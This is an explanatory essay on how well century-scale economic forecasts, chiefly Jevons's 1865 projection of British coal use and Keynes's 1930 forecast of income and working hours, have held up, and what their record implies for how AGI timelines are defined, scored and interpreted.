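# What the track record of century-scale economic forecasts implies for AGI timelines

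## Long-range forecasts and AGI timelines

An AGI timeline is a forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist, meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can. Some timelines give a single year and others a range, but the most useful attach a probability to each year. Economists and futurists have published similar long-range forecasts since the nineteenth century, estimating coal use, income, working hours and technology 20 to 100 years ahead. These forecasts include John Maynard Keynes's 1930 essay on the economy of 2030. Many of the forecast dates have passed, so anyone can compare the estimates with what happened. Nobody can check an AGI timeline this way until its date arrives, which is the main reason to look at the older forecasts.

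In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, a founder of the laboratory that became Google DeepMind, said he expected AGI within two to three years, down from the three to five he had given earlier that year (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). In November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, and called for a pause or a marked slowing of frontier development. Other informed forecasters put AGI around the middle of the century. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, warns that if the early dates are right, governments would have to radically compress much of their preparation, or events might overtake it.

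### Three questions inside one forecast

"When will AGI arrive?" runs together three questions that have different answers.

- When does the capability exist? The capability date is the date when a system can first do the work, probably inside the company that built it and perhaps without outsiders knowing.
- How fast does it spread? Diffusion is the passage of a technology into ordinary use by firms and households, and the adoption lag is the number of years this takes in a given place.
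- What does it do to output, work and wages?

Sarma and colleagues distinguish nearly the same stages, which they call capability existence, operational deployment and the onset of societal transformation. They observe that computer scientists usually forecast the first and economists the last. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked five groups of people what AI will do to the American economy.

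The same forecast can be right about capability and wrong about diffusion. In 1964, forecasters expected a "central data storage facility with wide access" for looking up information to be in use between 1971 and 1991, a horizon of 7 to 27 years. (A forecast's horizon is the time between making it and the date it is about.) The forecast was right about capability, because people were retrieving stored information over computer networks well within that window. Whether it was right about diffusion depends on the meaning of "wide". Muehlhauser (2019) points out in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that the forecast comes true in different decades depending on whether one requires thousands, millions or billions of users. If "wide access" meant most of the world's households, the forecast was wrong. The forecast did not cover output or wages.

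The relevant date depends on the decision. A dangerous capability can do harm before many people have access to it, so safety and security measures have to be planned around the date the capability arrives. Labour and education policy can wait until effects start to show in the economy, which leaves more time to watch and adjust.

### What counts as AGI

The broad definition of AGI given above covers several narrower ones, and forecasters do not all use the same one:

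- OpenAI's charter has systems that perform "most economically valuable work" at or above human level.
- Shane Legg, another founder of DeepMind, separates "minimal AGI", an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, from "full AGI", which also covers exceptional feats such as new scientific theories. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* gives his proposed test: the system passes all the typical tasks, and teams of people with full access to its workings then search for months without finding a weak point.
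- Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His test is to train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity.
- Lifland and colleagues forecast "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks.

The definition of AGI that comes closest to being scorable is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts). The system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour, and it must be on sale.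 The last two conditions are economic, so a working system that a laboratory kept to itself, or could run only at a higher cost, would not qualify.

The forecast date depends a good deal on how AGI is defined. Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which Sarma and colleagues summarise, the median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116, 69 years later, for "full automation of labor".

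The term "transformative AI" refers to AI's effects rather than its abilities. Holden Karnofsky of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy introduced it in 2016 to mean AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A collection of narrower systems might meet this definition, but an AGI that nobody deployed would not. Modellers often express the required change as a number, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth.

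Without a fixed definition of AGI, people can disagree about whether it has arrived, as they did in September 2026. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Within two weeks, Legg called such a declaration premature. He is a director of the new DeepMind Institute, which defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain and holds that current systems still fail at some basic tasks (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). If someone had forecast in 2016 that AGI would exist by the end of 2026, Brockman would score the forecast as correct, but Legg, on present evidence, would not.

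### How a forecast is scored

To be scored, a forecast must be precise enough to be true or false and must give a date on which to check it. Muehlhauser, who reviewed old long-range forecasts for Open Philanthropy, gives examples that do and don't meet this standard. A 1980 forecast that world population would rise from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000 meets it. A 1964 forecast that automation would advance by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" doesn't, because it leaves open whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count. Even a precise forecast needs data to check it against. Another 1980 forecast was that 400 cities would pass a million inhabitants by 2000, and the researchers who tried to check it had to do some guesswork because their sources gave figures for other years.

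The next requirement is a stated probability. If half of a forecaster's statements come true, that is a poor result for someone who was 90% sure of each but a good one for someone who was 50% sure. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster calls things 70% likely, about 70% of them happen. For a numerical quantity, the equivalent is a forecast interval, a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability. If a forecaster's 80% intervals contain the outcome only half the time, they are too narrow.

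If a forecaster gives ten statements a 90% probability each and five come true, the gap between probability and frequency is 0.4. A common calibration score is the square of this gap, here 0.16, where zero is perfect. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each statement's probability and its outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The five successes each contribute (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and the five failures each contribute 0.9² = 0.81, for an average of 0.41. Lower is better, and a forecaster who had said 50% every time would score 0.25. The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe.

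Good calibration does not by itself show skill, though. Anyone who gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads is well calibrated but adds no information. A forecaster can also be right often by choosing easy questions. A skilled forecaster should beat a baseline, which is a simple method applied to the same questions, such as a random guess among the possible answers, a poll of educated people at the time, or an extrapolation of the existing trend.

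The population forecast shows how much a forecast's apparent accuracy depends on the baseline. In the decade to 1975, world population grew by about 2% a year, or a little over 70 million people a year. Extending the percentage growth rate for 25 years gives about 6.7 billion in 2000, while extending the yearly increase gives about 5.9 billion. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion. The 1980 forecast of 6.35 billion clearly beat the first extrapolation and did about as well as the second. The forecast included no uncertainty interval, so there is no way to tell whether an error of a quarter of a billion people should have been surprising.

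The calibration of AGI timelines is hard to assess because calibration is a property of many forecasts, and the first AGI will arrive at most once. If someone gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 and it hasn't arrived by then, that is weak evidence against the forecaster. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts for calibration among the main weaknesses of the field. Evidence of calibration has to come from the same people's forecasts of nearer milestones, or from other people's forecasts of other things.

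### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often something has happened in comparable past cases, and the set of cases chosen as comparable is the reference class. If governing majorities in stable democracies had survived 24 of the last 40 elections, a forecaster asked about the next one would start at 60% and then adjust for the particular country. Muehlhauser reports that many Open Philanthropy staff think a base rate, when one is available, is often the best place to start.

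AGI has no obvious reference class because it has never been built, so forecasters have to borrow one, and their choice strongly affects the forecast. The electrification of American factories suggests slow diffusion, since productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after manufacturers first adopted electric power. ChatGPT suggests much faster diffusion, since it reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues cite both cases and warn against assuming that the historical delays will hold, because firms can distribute software almost instantly and sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment.

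The electrification figure measures productivity and the ChatGPT figure measures people trying a product, so the two cases conflict less than they seem to. People could easily try a technology very soon after its release, long before it raises productivity. A forecaster who uses ChatGPT's user numbers to predict wages is applying a reference class for diffusion to economic effects.

### Predictions and conditional projections

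A prediction is a claim about what will happen, while a conditional projection is a claim about what will happen if some condition holds, most often that a trend continues. The two can look identical in a headline, and critics of old forecasts often disagree about which one an author intended.

In March 2025 Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, published figures for what a "continuation of trend" would imply about AI capabilities by the end of 2026. About 18 months later, he reported in Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, that progress had been faster than those figures implied. Such a projection can be calculated correctly and still mislead anyone who reads it as a prediction, because it includes no estimate of how likely the trend is to continue, speed up or stall.

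Some forecasts depend on what people decide to do. Lifland and colleagues expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, provided there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its automated researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland and colleagues also urge a slowdown, and if they persuaded people to adopt one, the lack of such a system by the end of 2027 would not count against their forecast.

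In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026, the median expert gave 2050 as the year by which a majority of the panel would agree that AGI exists, assuming this happens before 2100. The median probability that it happens before 2100 was 80%. Together, these imply a chance of roughly 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% by 2050. The chance reaches 50% somewhat later, between 2050 and 2065, which is the 75% point of the conditional forecast. These figures are approximate because medians from separate questions do not combine exactly. Quoting 2050 as the experts' even-odds date leaves out the condition and makes their forecast seem earlier than it is.

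### Which past forecasts can be checked

Very few century-scale economic forecasts have come due. A hundred-year forecast can be checked by the end of 2026 only if it was made by 1926, before governments published regular national accounts and when few economists tried to put numbers on the distant future. Even Keynes's forecast won't come due for a few more years. People remember the surviving forecasts from that period because they were strikingly right or wrong, and these forecasts usually lack probabilities. They can therefore illustrate how an argument went wrong, but they can't be used to estimate an error rate. Muehlhauser makes a similar complaint about debates over long-range forecasting in general, where each side lists the examples that suit it.

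Forecasts of 10 to 50 years are more numerous and often easier to check, but systematic evidence about them is also scarce. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts for forecasts up to 25 years ahead, but when he published his main results in 2005, only a few of the 10-year forecasts and none of the 25-year forecasts had come due. In 2019 Muehlhauser could not find a study without serious flaws that scored a large and varied collection of forecasts of ten years or more.

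These intermediate horizons are closer to those of AGI timelines. A forecast made in 2026 for 2050 is for 24 years ahead, and Hassabis's is for two or three. The century-scale cases are more relevant to the third question, how a technology affects output, work and wages, because those effects may take decades to appear after the capability date. A result from one horizon may not hold at another, so an error rate for 25-year forecasts is a poor guide to a claim about 2028.

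## Jevons's 1865 forecast of British coal use

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons published *The Coal Question*, a book on how long Britain could keep increasing its use of coal, which then supplied nearly all the country's energy. He extended the growth of coal use 96 years, to 1961. This is one of the few century-scale economic projections whose end date has passed. His figure for 1961 was almost fourteen times too high, but some of the conclusions he drew from it were right. Critics and defenders have long disagreed about whether he meant the figure as a forecast.

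### The argument

Jevons took his growth rate from official returns, which began only in 1854. British mines raised 64.7 million long tons of coal that year (a long ton is about 1.6% heavier than a metric tonne) and 86.3 million in 1863, an average growth of 3.26% a year. Because coal use rose and fell with trade, he preferred to compare two boom years, 1854 and 1861, which gave 3.7%, but he settled on 3.5%. By "consumption" he meant everything the mines produced, including exports.

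At 3.5% a year a quantity grows by 41% in ten years, 5.6-fold in fifty and 31-fold in a hundred. Starting from 83.6 million tons in 1861, this gives:

- 1871: 83.6 × 1.035^10 = 117.9 million tons
- 1911: 83.6 × 1.035^50 = 466.9 million tons
- 1961: 83.6 × 1.035^100 = 2,607.5 million tons

Small differences in the growth rate have large effects over a century. At 3.26%, the 1961 figure would have been about 2,070 million tons. The gap between the two results is more than six times Britain's output in 1861.

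Jevons then added up the coal needed for the 110 years from 1861 to 1970. The sum is 83.6 × (1.035^110 − 1) / 0.035, or about 102,700 million tons. The geologist Edward Hull had estimated that Britain had 83,000 million tons within 4,000 feet of the surface. At the 1861 rate of use, that stock would have lasted almost 1,000 years. With 3.5% growth it would last 104 years, and a stock 50% larger would last only about 12 years longer.

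Jevons thought rising costs would stop the growth in coal use before Britain had mined all of this coal. The deepest mine then went down about 2,500 feet. He estimated that coal from an average depth of 2,000 feet would cost manufacturers nearly twice as much, while Americans would still be quarrying theirs from the banks of the Ohio. He also argued that substitutes, imports and more economical engines could not save British industry. He concluded that "we cannot long maintain our present rate of increase of consumption", and that the check to growth would become noticeable within a century. After that, he expected the country either to sink into poverty or to lose its young people to emigration every year.

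### How the projection compares with the record

Jevons's projection for 1871, six years after publication, was only 0.5% too high. He projected 117.9 million tons, and The Spectator reported in December 1872 that the official figure was 117,352,028 tons, praising "the power of scientific prediction". A simpler forecast that added the average yearly increase of 2.4 million tons, instead of compounding, would have given 107.7 million, which is 8% too low.

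The projection then exceeded actual output by a growing margin, from 27% in 1891 to 51% in 1901 and 72% in 1911, measured against the yearly series in FRED's *Coal Production for United Kingdom*. The table lists output separately from home use, and home use excludes exports and the coal that ships on foreign routes took on as fuel.

| Year | 3.5% growth from 1861 (million tons) | Actual output | Actual home use |
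|---|---|---|---|
| 1869 | 110 | 107.4 | 94.4 |
| 1903 | 355 | 230.3 | 167.0 |
| 1913 | 500 | 287.3 | 183.8 |
| 1961 | 2,607.5 | about 190 | 190.0 |

The 1906 edition of *The Coal Question* gives the figures for 1869 and 1903. The 1913 figures come from a minister's answer in Hansard (1937), the official record of Parliament. Hansard (1962) gives home use for 1961. Output in 1961 was 181.9 million tons from deep mines (Hansard, *Coal production*) plus roughly 9 million from opencast sites (Department of Energy and Climate Change, *60th Anniversary Digest of United Kingdom Energy Statistics*, 2009).

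British coal output peaked in 1913, when Britain exported a third of its coal. Britain's own coal use peaked in 1956, at 221 million tonnes, and had fallen to just under 1 million by 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *UK emissions fall 2.4% in 2025 as coal hits 400-year low*.

A lower growth rate would only have postponed the error. A. W. Flux, the economist who edited the 1906 edition, repeated the calculation with the rate of the previous thirty years, about 2%. This gave an average output of 260 million tons a year for 1905 to 1914, close to the actual average of 263 million. For the next decade it gave 316 million, more than British mines ever produced in a year. Output peaked in 1913, and nothing in the earlier growth figures indicated that date.

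A straight-line projection, adding 2.4 million tons a year, would have been less accurate than Jevons's compound-growth projection in 1871 but more accurate later. For 1913 it would have been 27% too low, while Jevons's was 74% too high. For 1961 it would have been about 70% too high, while Jevons's was almost fourteen times the actual figure.

### Why coal use grew so much less

Jevons considered petroleum, although the usual explanation for his forecast's error is that he failed to foresee oil. He called petroleum "the Essence of Coal" and thought its natural supply far more limited than coal's (quoted in Resilience, *Jevons' coal question*, 2011). By 1961 Britain was using oil equivalent to 70.8 million tons of coal.

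But oil accounts for only a small part of the error. All the fuels Britain used in 1961 came to 264.3 million tons of coal equivalent, according to Hansard figures. Jevons's figure of 2,607.5 million tons would still have been about ten times too high even if Britain had burned coal for every purpose. Britain used about 76 million tons of coal in 1861, excluding exports, so its energy use grew by roughly 1.3% a year over the century, compared with the 3.5% Jevons assumed in his projection.

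Growth in British coal use slowed partly because the 1850s and 1860s had been unusual. Factories, railways and ships were adopting steam power for the first time, so coal use grew faster than it could once steam was the normal source of power. R. Price-Williams, whom a royal commission on coal consulted after Jevons's book appeared, gave this as his reason for expecting growth to slow. Flux later found a similar slowdown after about 1865 in neighbouring European countries.

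Engines and furnaces also became more efficient. The best steam engines burned 5.9 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour in 1850 and 1.0 pound in 1900. The economist H. W. Singer, quoted by Resilience, estimated that more efficient use between 1924 and 1935 left industrial coal consumption 28% lower than it would otherwise have been. The mix of industries also changed. Iron and steel's share of the coal used in Britain fell from a third in 1869 to a sixth in 1903.

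Lost exports explain most of the fall in output between the world wars. From 1913 to 1936, output fell by 58.9 million tons and exports by 48.0 million, while home use fell by only 7.9 million. German mines had become more productive than British ones, and navies and merchant fleets were switching to oil. This loss of exports resembles the decline Jevons predicted. According to Resilience, British miners worked deeper and thinner seams, and their output per hour fell from about 0.14 to 0.11 tons between 1865 and 1913, until British coal cost too much to compete abroad.

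Natural gas came too late to affect the 1961 comparison. The Department of Energy and Climate Change puts British gas use at practically nothing in 1958, 3 million tonnes of oil equivalent in 1968 and 41 million in 1978. Gas later contributed to coal's collapse.

### The Jevons paradox

Many of Jevons's contemporaries thought that better engines would make the coal last longer. He replied that efficiency raises total coal use, a claim now called the Jevons paradox. If a blast furnace needs less coal for each ton of iron, the trade becomes more profitable, iron gets cheaper and people buy more of it. The additional furnaces can then burn more coal than the improvement saved. He wrote that Thomas Savery's early steam engine, which was so wasteful that hardly anyone used it, "consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high".

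Whether more efficient engines raise total coal use depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Suppose an improvement halves both the coal needed for each unit of work and the price of that work. If people then buy 50% more work, coal use falls to 1.5 × 0.5 = 75% of its old level. If they buy three times as much, it rises to 150%. Economists call the first case a rebound effect, because extra demand cancels part of the saving, and the second a Jevons paradox. Since fuel is only part of the cost of running an engine, the price of work usually falls by less than half, so demand must respond even more strongly to price for coal use to rise.

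The later evidence is mixed. Between 1869 and 1903, world pig-iron production roughly quadrupled, while the coal used to make iron and steel probably doubled. This fits the paradox, although railways and population growth would have raised demand for iron anyway. British coal use in iron and steel fell from 32.5 to 28 million tons over the same period because much of the growth was in other countries, so someone who looked only at British data would have drawn the opposite conclusion.

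Twentieth-century Britain gives the paradox less support. Home coal use fell from 180.4 million tons in 1924 to 164.5 million in 1935, the years of Singer's large savings, though oil and the slump of the early 1930s also reduced it. Department of Energy and Climate Change figures show that final energy use, which is all energy reaching homes, businesses and transport, rose by only 18% between 1948 and 2008. The paradox seems most likely to hold when a technology is new and a lower price creates many new uses, as with steam in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014) reports that ecological economists still treat the paradox as a founding insight of their field. It also notes that Keynes, in 1936, found Jevons's wider argument about coal "over-strained and exaggerated".

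### Was it a forecast?

Flux complained in his preface that two royal commissions had treated Jevons's table of future coal use as a prophecy and then discredited him when it failed. Flux read the table as a conditional projection meant to show that its condition could not hold.

The text mostly supports reading Jevons's figures as hypothetical. He described his total for the 110 years as "always hypothetically" stated, and wrote that he was "far from asserting" that Britain would mine to 4,000 feet in little more than a century. His caption to the graph at the front of the book, reproduced by the Victorian Web, describes the curve as "showing the impossibility of a long continuance of that progress". He caused some of the confusion himself by introducing the table as the "future probable consumption of coal". Still, it is a mistake to score 2,607.5 million tons as his prediction for 1961,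 because he said Britain would never reach that number.

The defence does not cover everything in the book, because Jevons also made predictions of his own:

- Growth would slow perceptibly within a century. It did so within about twenty years.
- If the check came within half a century, consumption would by then probably be three or four times its current level. Output in 1913 was 3.3 times that of 1863, though home use had only about doubled since 1869.
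- Coal would become more expensive. By 1900 to 1904 its export price, without tax, was about 25% higher than in the late 1860s, while prices in general had fallen by nearly 30%.
- Nothing better would replace coal. Oil and gas did.
- The end of growth in coal would end the growth of national prosperity. Britain lost its industrial lead but stayed prosperous, and later generations were far richer than Jevons's.

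The first prediction deserves little credit, since hardly any physical quantity can grow by 3.5% a year for centuries. The second and third were more specific and did well. Jevons's serious mistake was the last prediction. He showed that the supply of one input could not keep growing at the same rate, and inferred that the economy couldn't either.

### Extrapolating computing power

Some AGI forecasters use computing power much as Jevons used coal. They take a measurable input that has grown exponentially and extend the curve until it reaches the amount they think AGI will need.

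Computing power has grown much faster than coal use did, so extrapolating its growth is useful over a shorter period. If the computing power used to train the largest models quadrupled every year, it would grow about a millionfold in ten years. At Jevons's rate of 3.5% a year, that would take 400 years. Limits on money, electricity and chip production could therefore interrupt the trend within years, and a curve that fits the past decade well would not show when.

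Nobody knows how much computing power AGI requires, but if the available computing power quadruples every year, a requirement ten times larger delays AGI by only 1.7 years. If growth stopped just short of the requirement, the delay could be indefinite. A forecast based on this growth therefore depends much more on how long the growth lasts than on the exact requirement.

However, slower growth in computing power would not by itself rule out AGI. Better algorithms can achieve the same result with less computation, much as better engines got more work from a ton of coal, and a new method might replace the current one as oil replaced coal. Such gains need not reduce demand for chips, because people may find many more uses for cheaper AI. Forecasts of AGI may therefore be too early if they extend the computing curve indefinitely, or too late if they assume that progress stops when the curve flattens.

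## Keynes's 1930 forecast of income and working hours

In 1930 the British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that people in rich countries would be four to eight times better off within a century, and he suggested that they might work only 15 hours a week. Although 2030 is still four years away, most of the result is already clear. Incomes have risen about as much as he predicted, but working hours have fallen far less. Unlike Jevons, who wrongly expected Britain's growth to end, Keynes was right that growth would continue, but he overestimated how much of the gain people would take as free time.

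Both claims come from a short essay, *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). Keynes first gave it as a talk to small societies in 1928, expanded it for a lecture in Madrid in June 1930 and published it that October, during a slump.

### What Keynes predicted

Keynes expected growth to come from more capital and better technology. He reckoned that capital growing by 2% a year would grow to seven and a half times its size in a century (the exact figure is 7.2). He also thought technical efficiency was improving by more than 1% a year, which compounds to at least 2.7 times over the same period. From this he predicted that the standard of life in "progressive countries" (mainly Europe and the United States) would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years.

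A fourfold rise over 100 years requires annual growth of 4^(1/100) − 1, or 1.4%, and an eightfold rise requires 8^(1/100) − 1, or 2.1%. The two ends of Keynes's range therefore differ by only 0.7 percentage points of annual growth. He attached no probability to the range. The forecast was bold for its time, because British income per person had fallen slightly since the start of the First World War. *Revisiting Keynes* (Pecchi and Piga, 2008), a collection of economists' essays about the forecast, notes this decline. Anyone who extended that trend would have predicted no growth.

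Keynes's argument that higher incomes would bring more leisure relied on a distinction between absolute and relative needs. People feel absolute needs, such as food and shelter, whatever their neighbours have, but feel relative needs only because satisfying them makes them superior to others. He accepted that relative needs may be insatiable, since the standard rises as everyone gets richer. But he thought people would soon satisfy their absolute needs and then prefer to spend their energy on other things. Humanity might therefore solve, or nearly solve, the "economic problem" of subsistence within a century. He expected that people would still want some work to feel content, so they would share out what was left in three-hour shifts or a 15-hour week.

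Keynes was less definite about hours than about income. He introduced his forecast for the standard of life with "I would predict", but wrote only that a 15-hour week "may put off the problem for a great while". Bibow (2024), in *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren—90 Years Later*, doubts that Keynes expected 15 hours to be the norm by 2030 and reads the essay as describing a gradual change with no fixed endpoint. That reading is fair, but Keynes clearly expected a large move towards leisure, and his forecast can be wrong about the size of that move even if he gave no precise figure.

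Keynes also assumed that there would be no important wars and no important increase in population. The Second World War followed, and the world's population has roughly quadrupled. But these failed assumptions don't explain why his forecast of working hours was wrong, because he listed war and population among the things that would govern the pace of economic progress, and incomes still grew as he predicted.

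### Income since 1930

The economic historian Nicholas Crafts tested the forecast in *The 15-Hour Week* (*Economica*, 2022) and found that British output per person in 2011 was 5.15 times its 1931 level. That is growth of 2.1% a year, at the top of Keynes's range, even though Britain grew more slowly than most other advanced economies. Consumption per person, a closer measure of living standards, rose 4.7-fold. Even with no growth after 2011, British output per person would be within Keynes's range in 2030. To reach eight times the 1931 level by then, it would have needed to grow 2.3% a year from 2011, faster than in the previous 80 years.

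*Why Are We Still Working This Hard?* (Stella, 2026) reports that US output per person in 2024 was 7.8 times its 1930 level. The slump had already begun in 1930, so a comparison with 1929 would give a somewhat lower multiple, still well within Keynes's range.

Keynes's claim that the economic problem would be nearly solved is harder to score because he gave no test for it. Rich countries have nearly solved it for the average person if the problem is subsistence, but not if solving it means that people stop wanting more. Keynes also left most of the world out of his forecast. Fabrizio Zilibotti, a contributor to Pecchi and Piga's collection, found that average output per person across about 127 countries, weighted by population, grew by 2.9% a year between 1950 and 2000, enough for a fourfold rise. Sub-Saharan Africa made little progress in the same period.

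### Working hours since 1930

Crafts's figures for British men allow for part-time work, holidays, strikes and sickness. The weekly figures here are the yearly ones divided by 52.

| Year | Hours per year | Hours per week | Output per person (1931 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 | 2,500 | 48.1 | 100 |
| 1951 | 2,333 | 44.9 | 143 |
| 1971 | 2,157 | 41.5 | 247 |
| 1991 | 2,044 | 39.3 | 377 |
| 2011 | 1,840 | 35.4 | 515 |
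| Keynes, for 2030 | 780 | 15 | 400 to 800 |

Men's hours have changed little since 2011. Official figures reported by Personnel Today show that men worked 38.6 hours a week in 1998 and 35.3 in 2022, while women's hours rose from 26.5 to 27.9. For men and women together, the Office for National Statistics counted 1,089.7 million hours a week among 34.4 million workers in January to March 2026. That is 31.7 hours each, compared with 32.1 in the winter of 2023–24. The average would have to more than halve in four years to reach Keynes's 15 hours by 2030. If British men's hours kept falling at their 1931–2011 rate of 0.4% a year, they would reach 15 a week in the 2230s.

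Crafts restated Keynes's forecast as an increase in time away from paid work. Someone who sleeps eight hours a night has 112 waking hours a week. In 1931 the average working man spent 48.1 of them at work, which left 63.9 for leisure and home production (unpaid work such as cooking, cleaning and repairs). Keynes's 15-hour week would leave 97 hours, or 52% more. By 2011 men had 76.6 hours, or 20% more than in 1931.

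Extrapolating the past trend in working hours would have given a more accurate forecast than Keynes's. Zilibotti cites estimates that annual hours per worker fell by almost 30% between 1870 and 1930 in both Europe and the United States. If hours had continued to fall at that rate from 48.1 a week, they would reach about 27 in 2030. This is still too low, but the error is less than half as large as Keynes's. Keynes correctly expected hours to fall, but he expected them to fall much faster than they ever had.

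People could have chosen much shorter hours. Stella calculates that an hour of work in American business now produces two and a half times what it did in 1973, so a 16-hour week, close to Keynes's 15-hour week, would produce what 40 hours did then. Yet Americans worked 10% more hours in business per head of population in 2024 than in 1973. Some forecasters of the 1960s expected automation to bring much more leisure, and the banker Jamie Dimon and Bill Gates now say that AI could bring a two- or three-day working week. *AI will not give you Fridays off* (Schawbel, 2026) disputes that claim.

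### Leisure over a lifetime

The weekly comparison leaves out retirement, so Crafts estimated how a 20-year-old man could expect to divide the rest of his life between paid work and everything else.

He began with the expected length of retirement. For each age from 50 to 89, he weighted a man's remaining life expectancy by the chance of retiring at that age. That chance depends on the man surviving to that age, still being in the labour force and then leaving it. The calculation gave 4.66 years of retirement for 1931 and 16.37 for 2011.

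A year has 5,844 waking hours if a person sleeps eight hours a night. A 20-year-old man could expect 47.1 more years of life in 1931 and 59.4 in 2011. Crafts assumed that he would work the average annual hours until he retired:

- In 1931, paid work came to (47.1 − 4.66) × 2,500 = 106,100 hours. This left 5,844 × 47.1 − 106,100 = 169,152 hours for leisure and home production.
- In 2011, paid work came to (59.4 − 16.37) × 1,840 = 79,175 hours, which left 267,959.

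Time spent on leisure and home production rose by 58%. About 69% of the extra hours came in retirement. Before retirement, this time rose by only 21%, and more than half of that increase came from longer holidays, which grew from 2.2 to 5.8 weeks a year.

Keynes made no forecast for a whole lifetime, so Crafts constructed one. Crafts assumed a 15-hour week, the 1931 share of men in the labour force up to age 65, and retirement for everyone at 65. He used life expectancy figures from 1961 because a leading 1930s projection showed death rates no longer falling after about 1965. On these assumptions, Keynes would have predicted an increase of 53%, slightly less than the actual increase for men.

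| Expected hours for a man aged 20 | 1931 | 2011 | Keynes-type forecast for 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work | 106,100 | 79,175 | 35,233 |
| Home production | 12,183 | 44,496 | 13,025 |
| Leisure | 156,969 | 223,463 | 245,695 |
| Leisure and home production | 169,152 | 267,959 | 258,720 |

This result depends heavily on longer lives. Of the 98,807 extra hours, about 71,900 come from living 12.3 years longer and only 26,900 from doing less paid work. In 2011, men could expect to work for about 43 years, slightly more than in 1931. If Keynes had known the life expectancy of 2011, the same method would have given him about 312,000 hours of leisure and home production, an increase of 84%. Men got more free time than he implied, despite doing more than twice as much paid work as he implied, because they lived longer than demographers expected.

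The estimates also assume that a 20-year-old expects the death and retirement rates of his own time to last for the rest of his life. If they are based instead on the rates men experienced as they aged, with projections for later years, expected time in retirement rose by 8.0 years between 1931 and 2011 instead of 11.7.

Zilibotti made a similar calculation for men and women together, measuring paid work as a share of waking life from age 15. Keynes's forecast implied a share of 7.6%. The actual share in 2000 was about 14% for someone with a 30-hour week, as in much of Europe, and 18% for someone with a 38-hour week, as in the United States. Keynes's forecast was therefore roughly half the actual share.

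Leisure alone, excluding home production, also grew less than Keynes would have expected. Crafts used time diaries to separate the two, but Britain has none for 1931, so he assumed, based on American evidence, that men in 1931 did half as much unpaid work as in the 1970s. On that assumption, lifetime leisure rose by 42%, compared with 56.5% in the Keynes-type forecast. The rise was 37% if he assumed a quarter as much unpaid work and 48% if he assumed three quarters, both below the forecast.

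The reason is that men's lifetime home production more than tripled. The share of married women in employment rose from 10% in 1931 to 49% in 1971, and men took on more of the housework. Keynes wrote as if the worker were a man and did not mention this large shift of paid work from men to women. Crafts's lifetime estimates cover only men, so they can't show whether women gained as much leisure.

### Income and substitution effects

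Higher wages affect working hours in two opposite ways. Through the income effect, people can afford more time off, so they work less. Through the substitution effect, each hour off costs more in lost pay, so they work more. Keynes relied on the income effect. Gary Becker and Luis Rayo, writing in Pecchi and Piga's collection, think that ignoring the substitution effect was one of his main errors.

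The two effects can cancel, as they do under a standard formula for preferences called Cobb-Douglas. In this formula, a person values consumption C and leisure L according to C^a × L^(1−a), where a is the weight on consumption. A person with T waking hours a week and no income except wages does best by working a × T hours, whatever the wage. If a is 0.36 and T is 112, that is about 40 hours a week. Doubling the wage doubles consumption and leaves hours unchanged.

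Income from property changes the answer because it makes people richer without raising the pay they lose by taking an hour off. If the same person also receives property income worth 40 hours' pay each week, the best choice is to work 0.36 × 112 − 0.64 × 40, or about 15 hours a week. Becker and Rayo suggest that Keynes was misled because he based his picture of the future on the idle rich of his day, who lived on land and investments, whereas most of the people who later became rich had to work for their incomes. Whether people would live on wages or on property after AGI therefore matters for any forecast of their working hours.

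The evidence for a stronger substitution effect is mixed. Becker and Rayo point out that average hours per American adult have not fallen much since 1960, although hourly pay has risen a great deal. In the British diaries, men with higher education did less paid work than other men in 1974 (320 minutes a day compared with 356) but more in 2014 (332 compared with 318). This would be expected if high pay now draws people into longer hours, but better-paid jobs may also have become more interesting.

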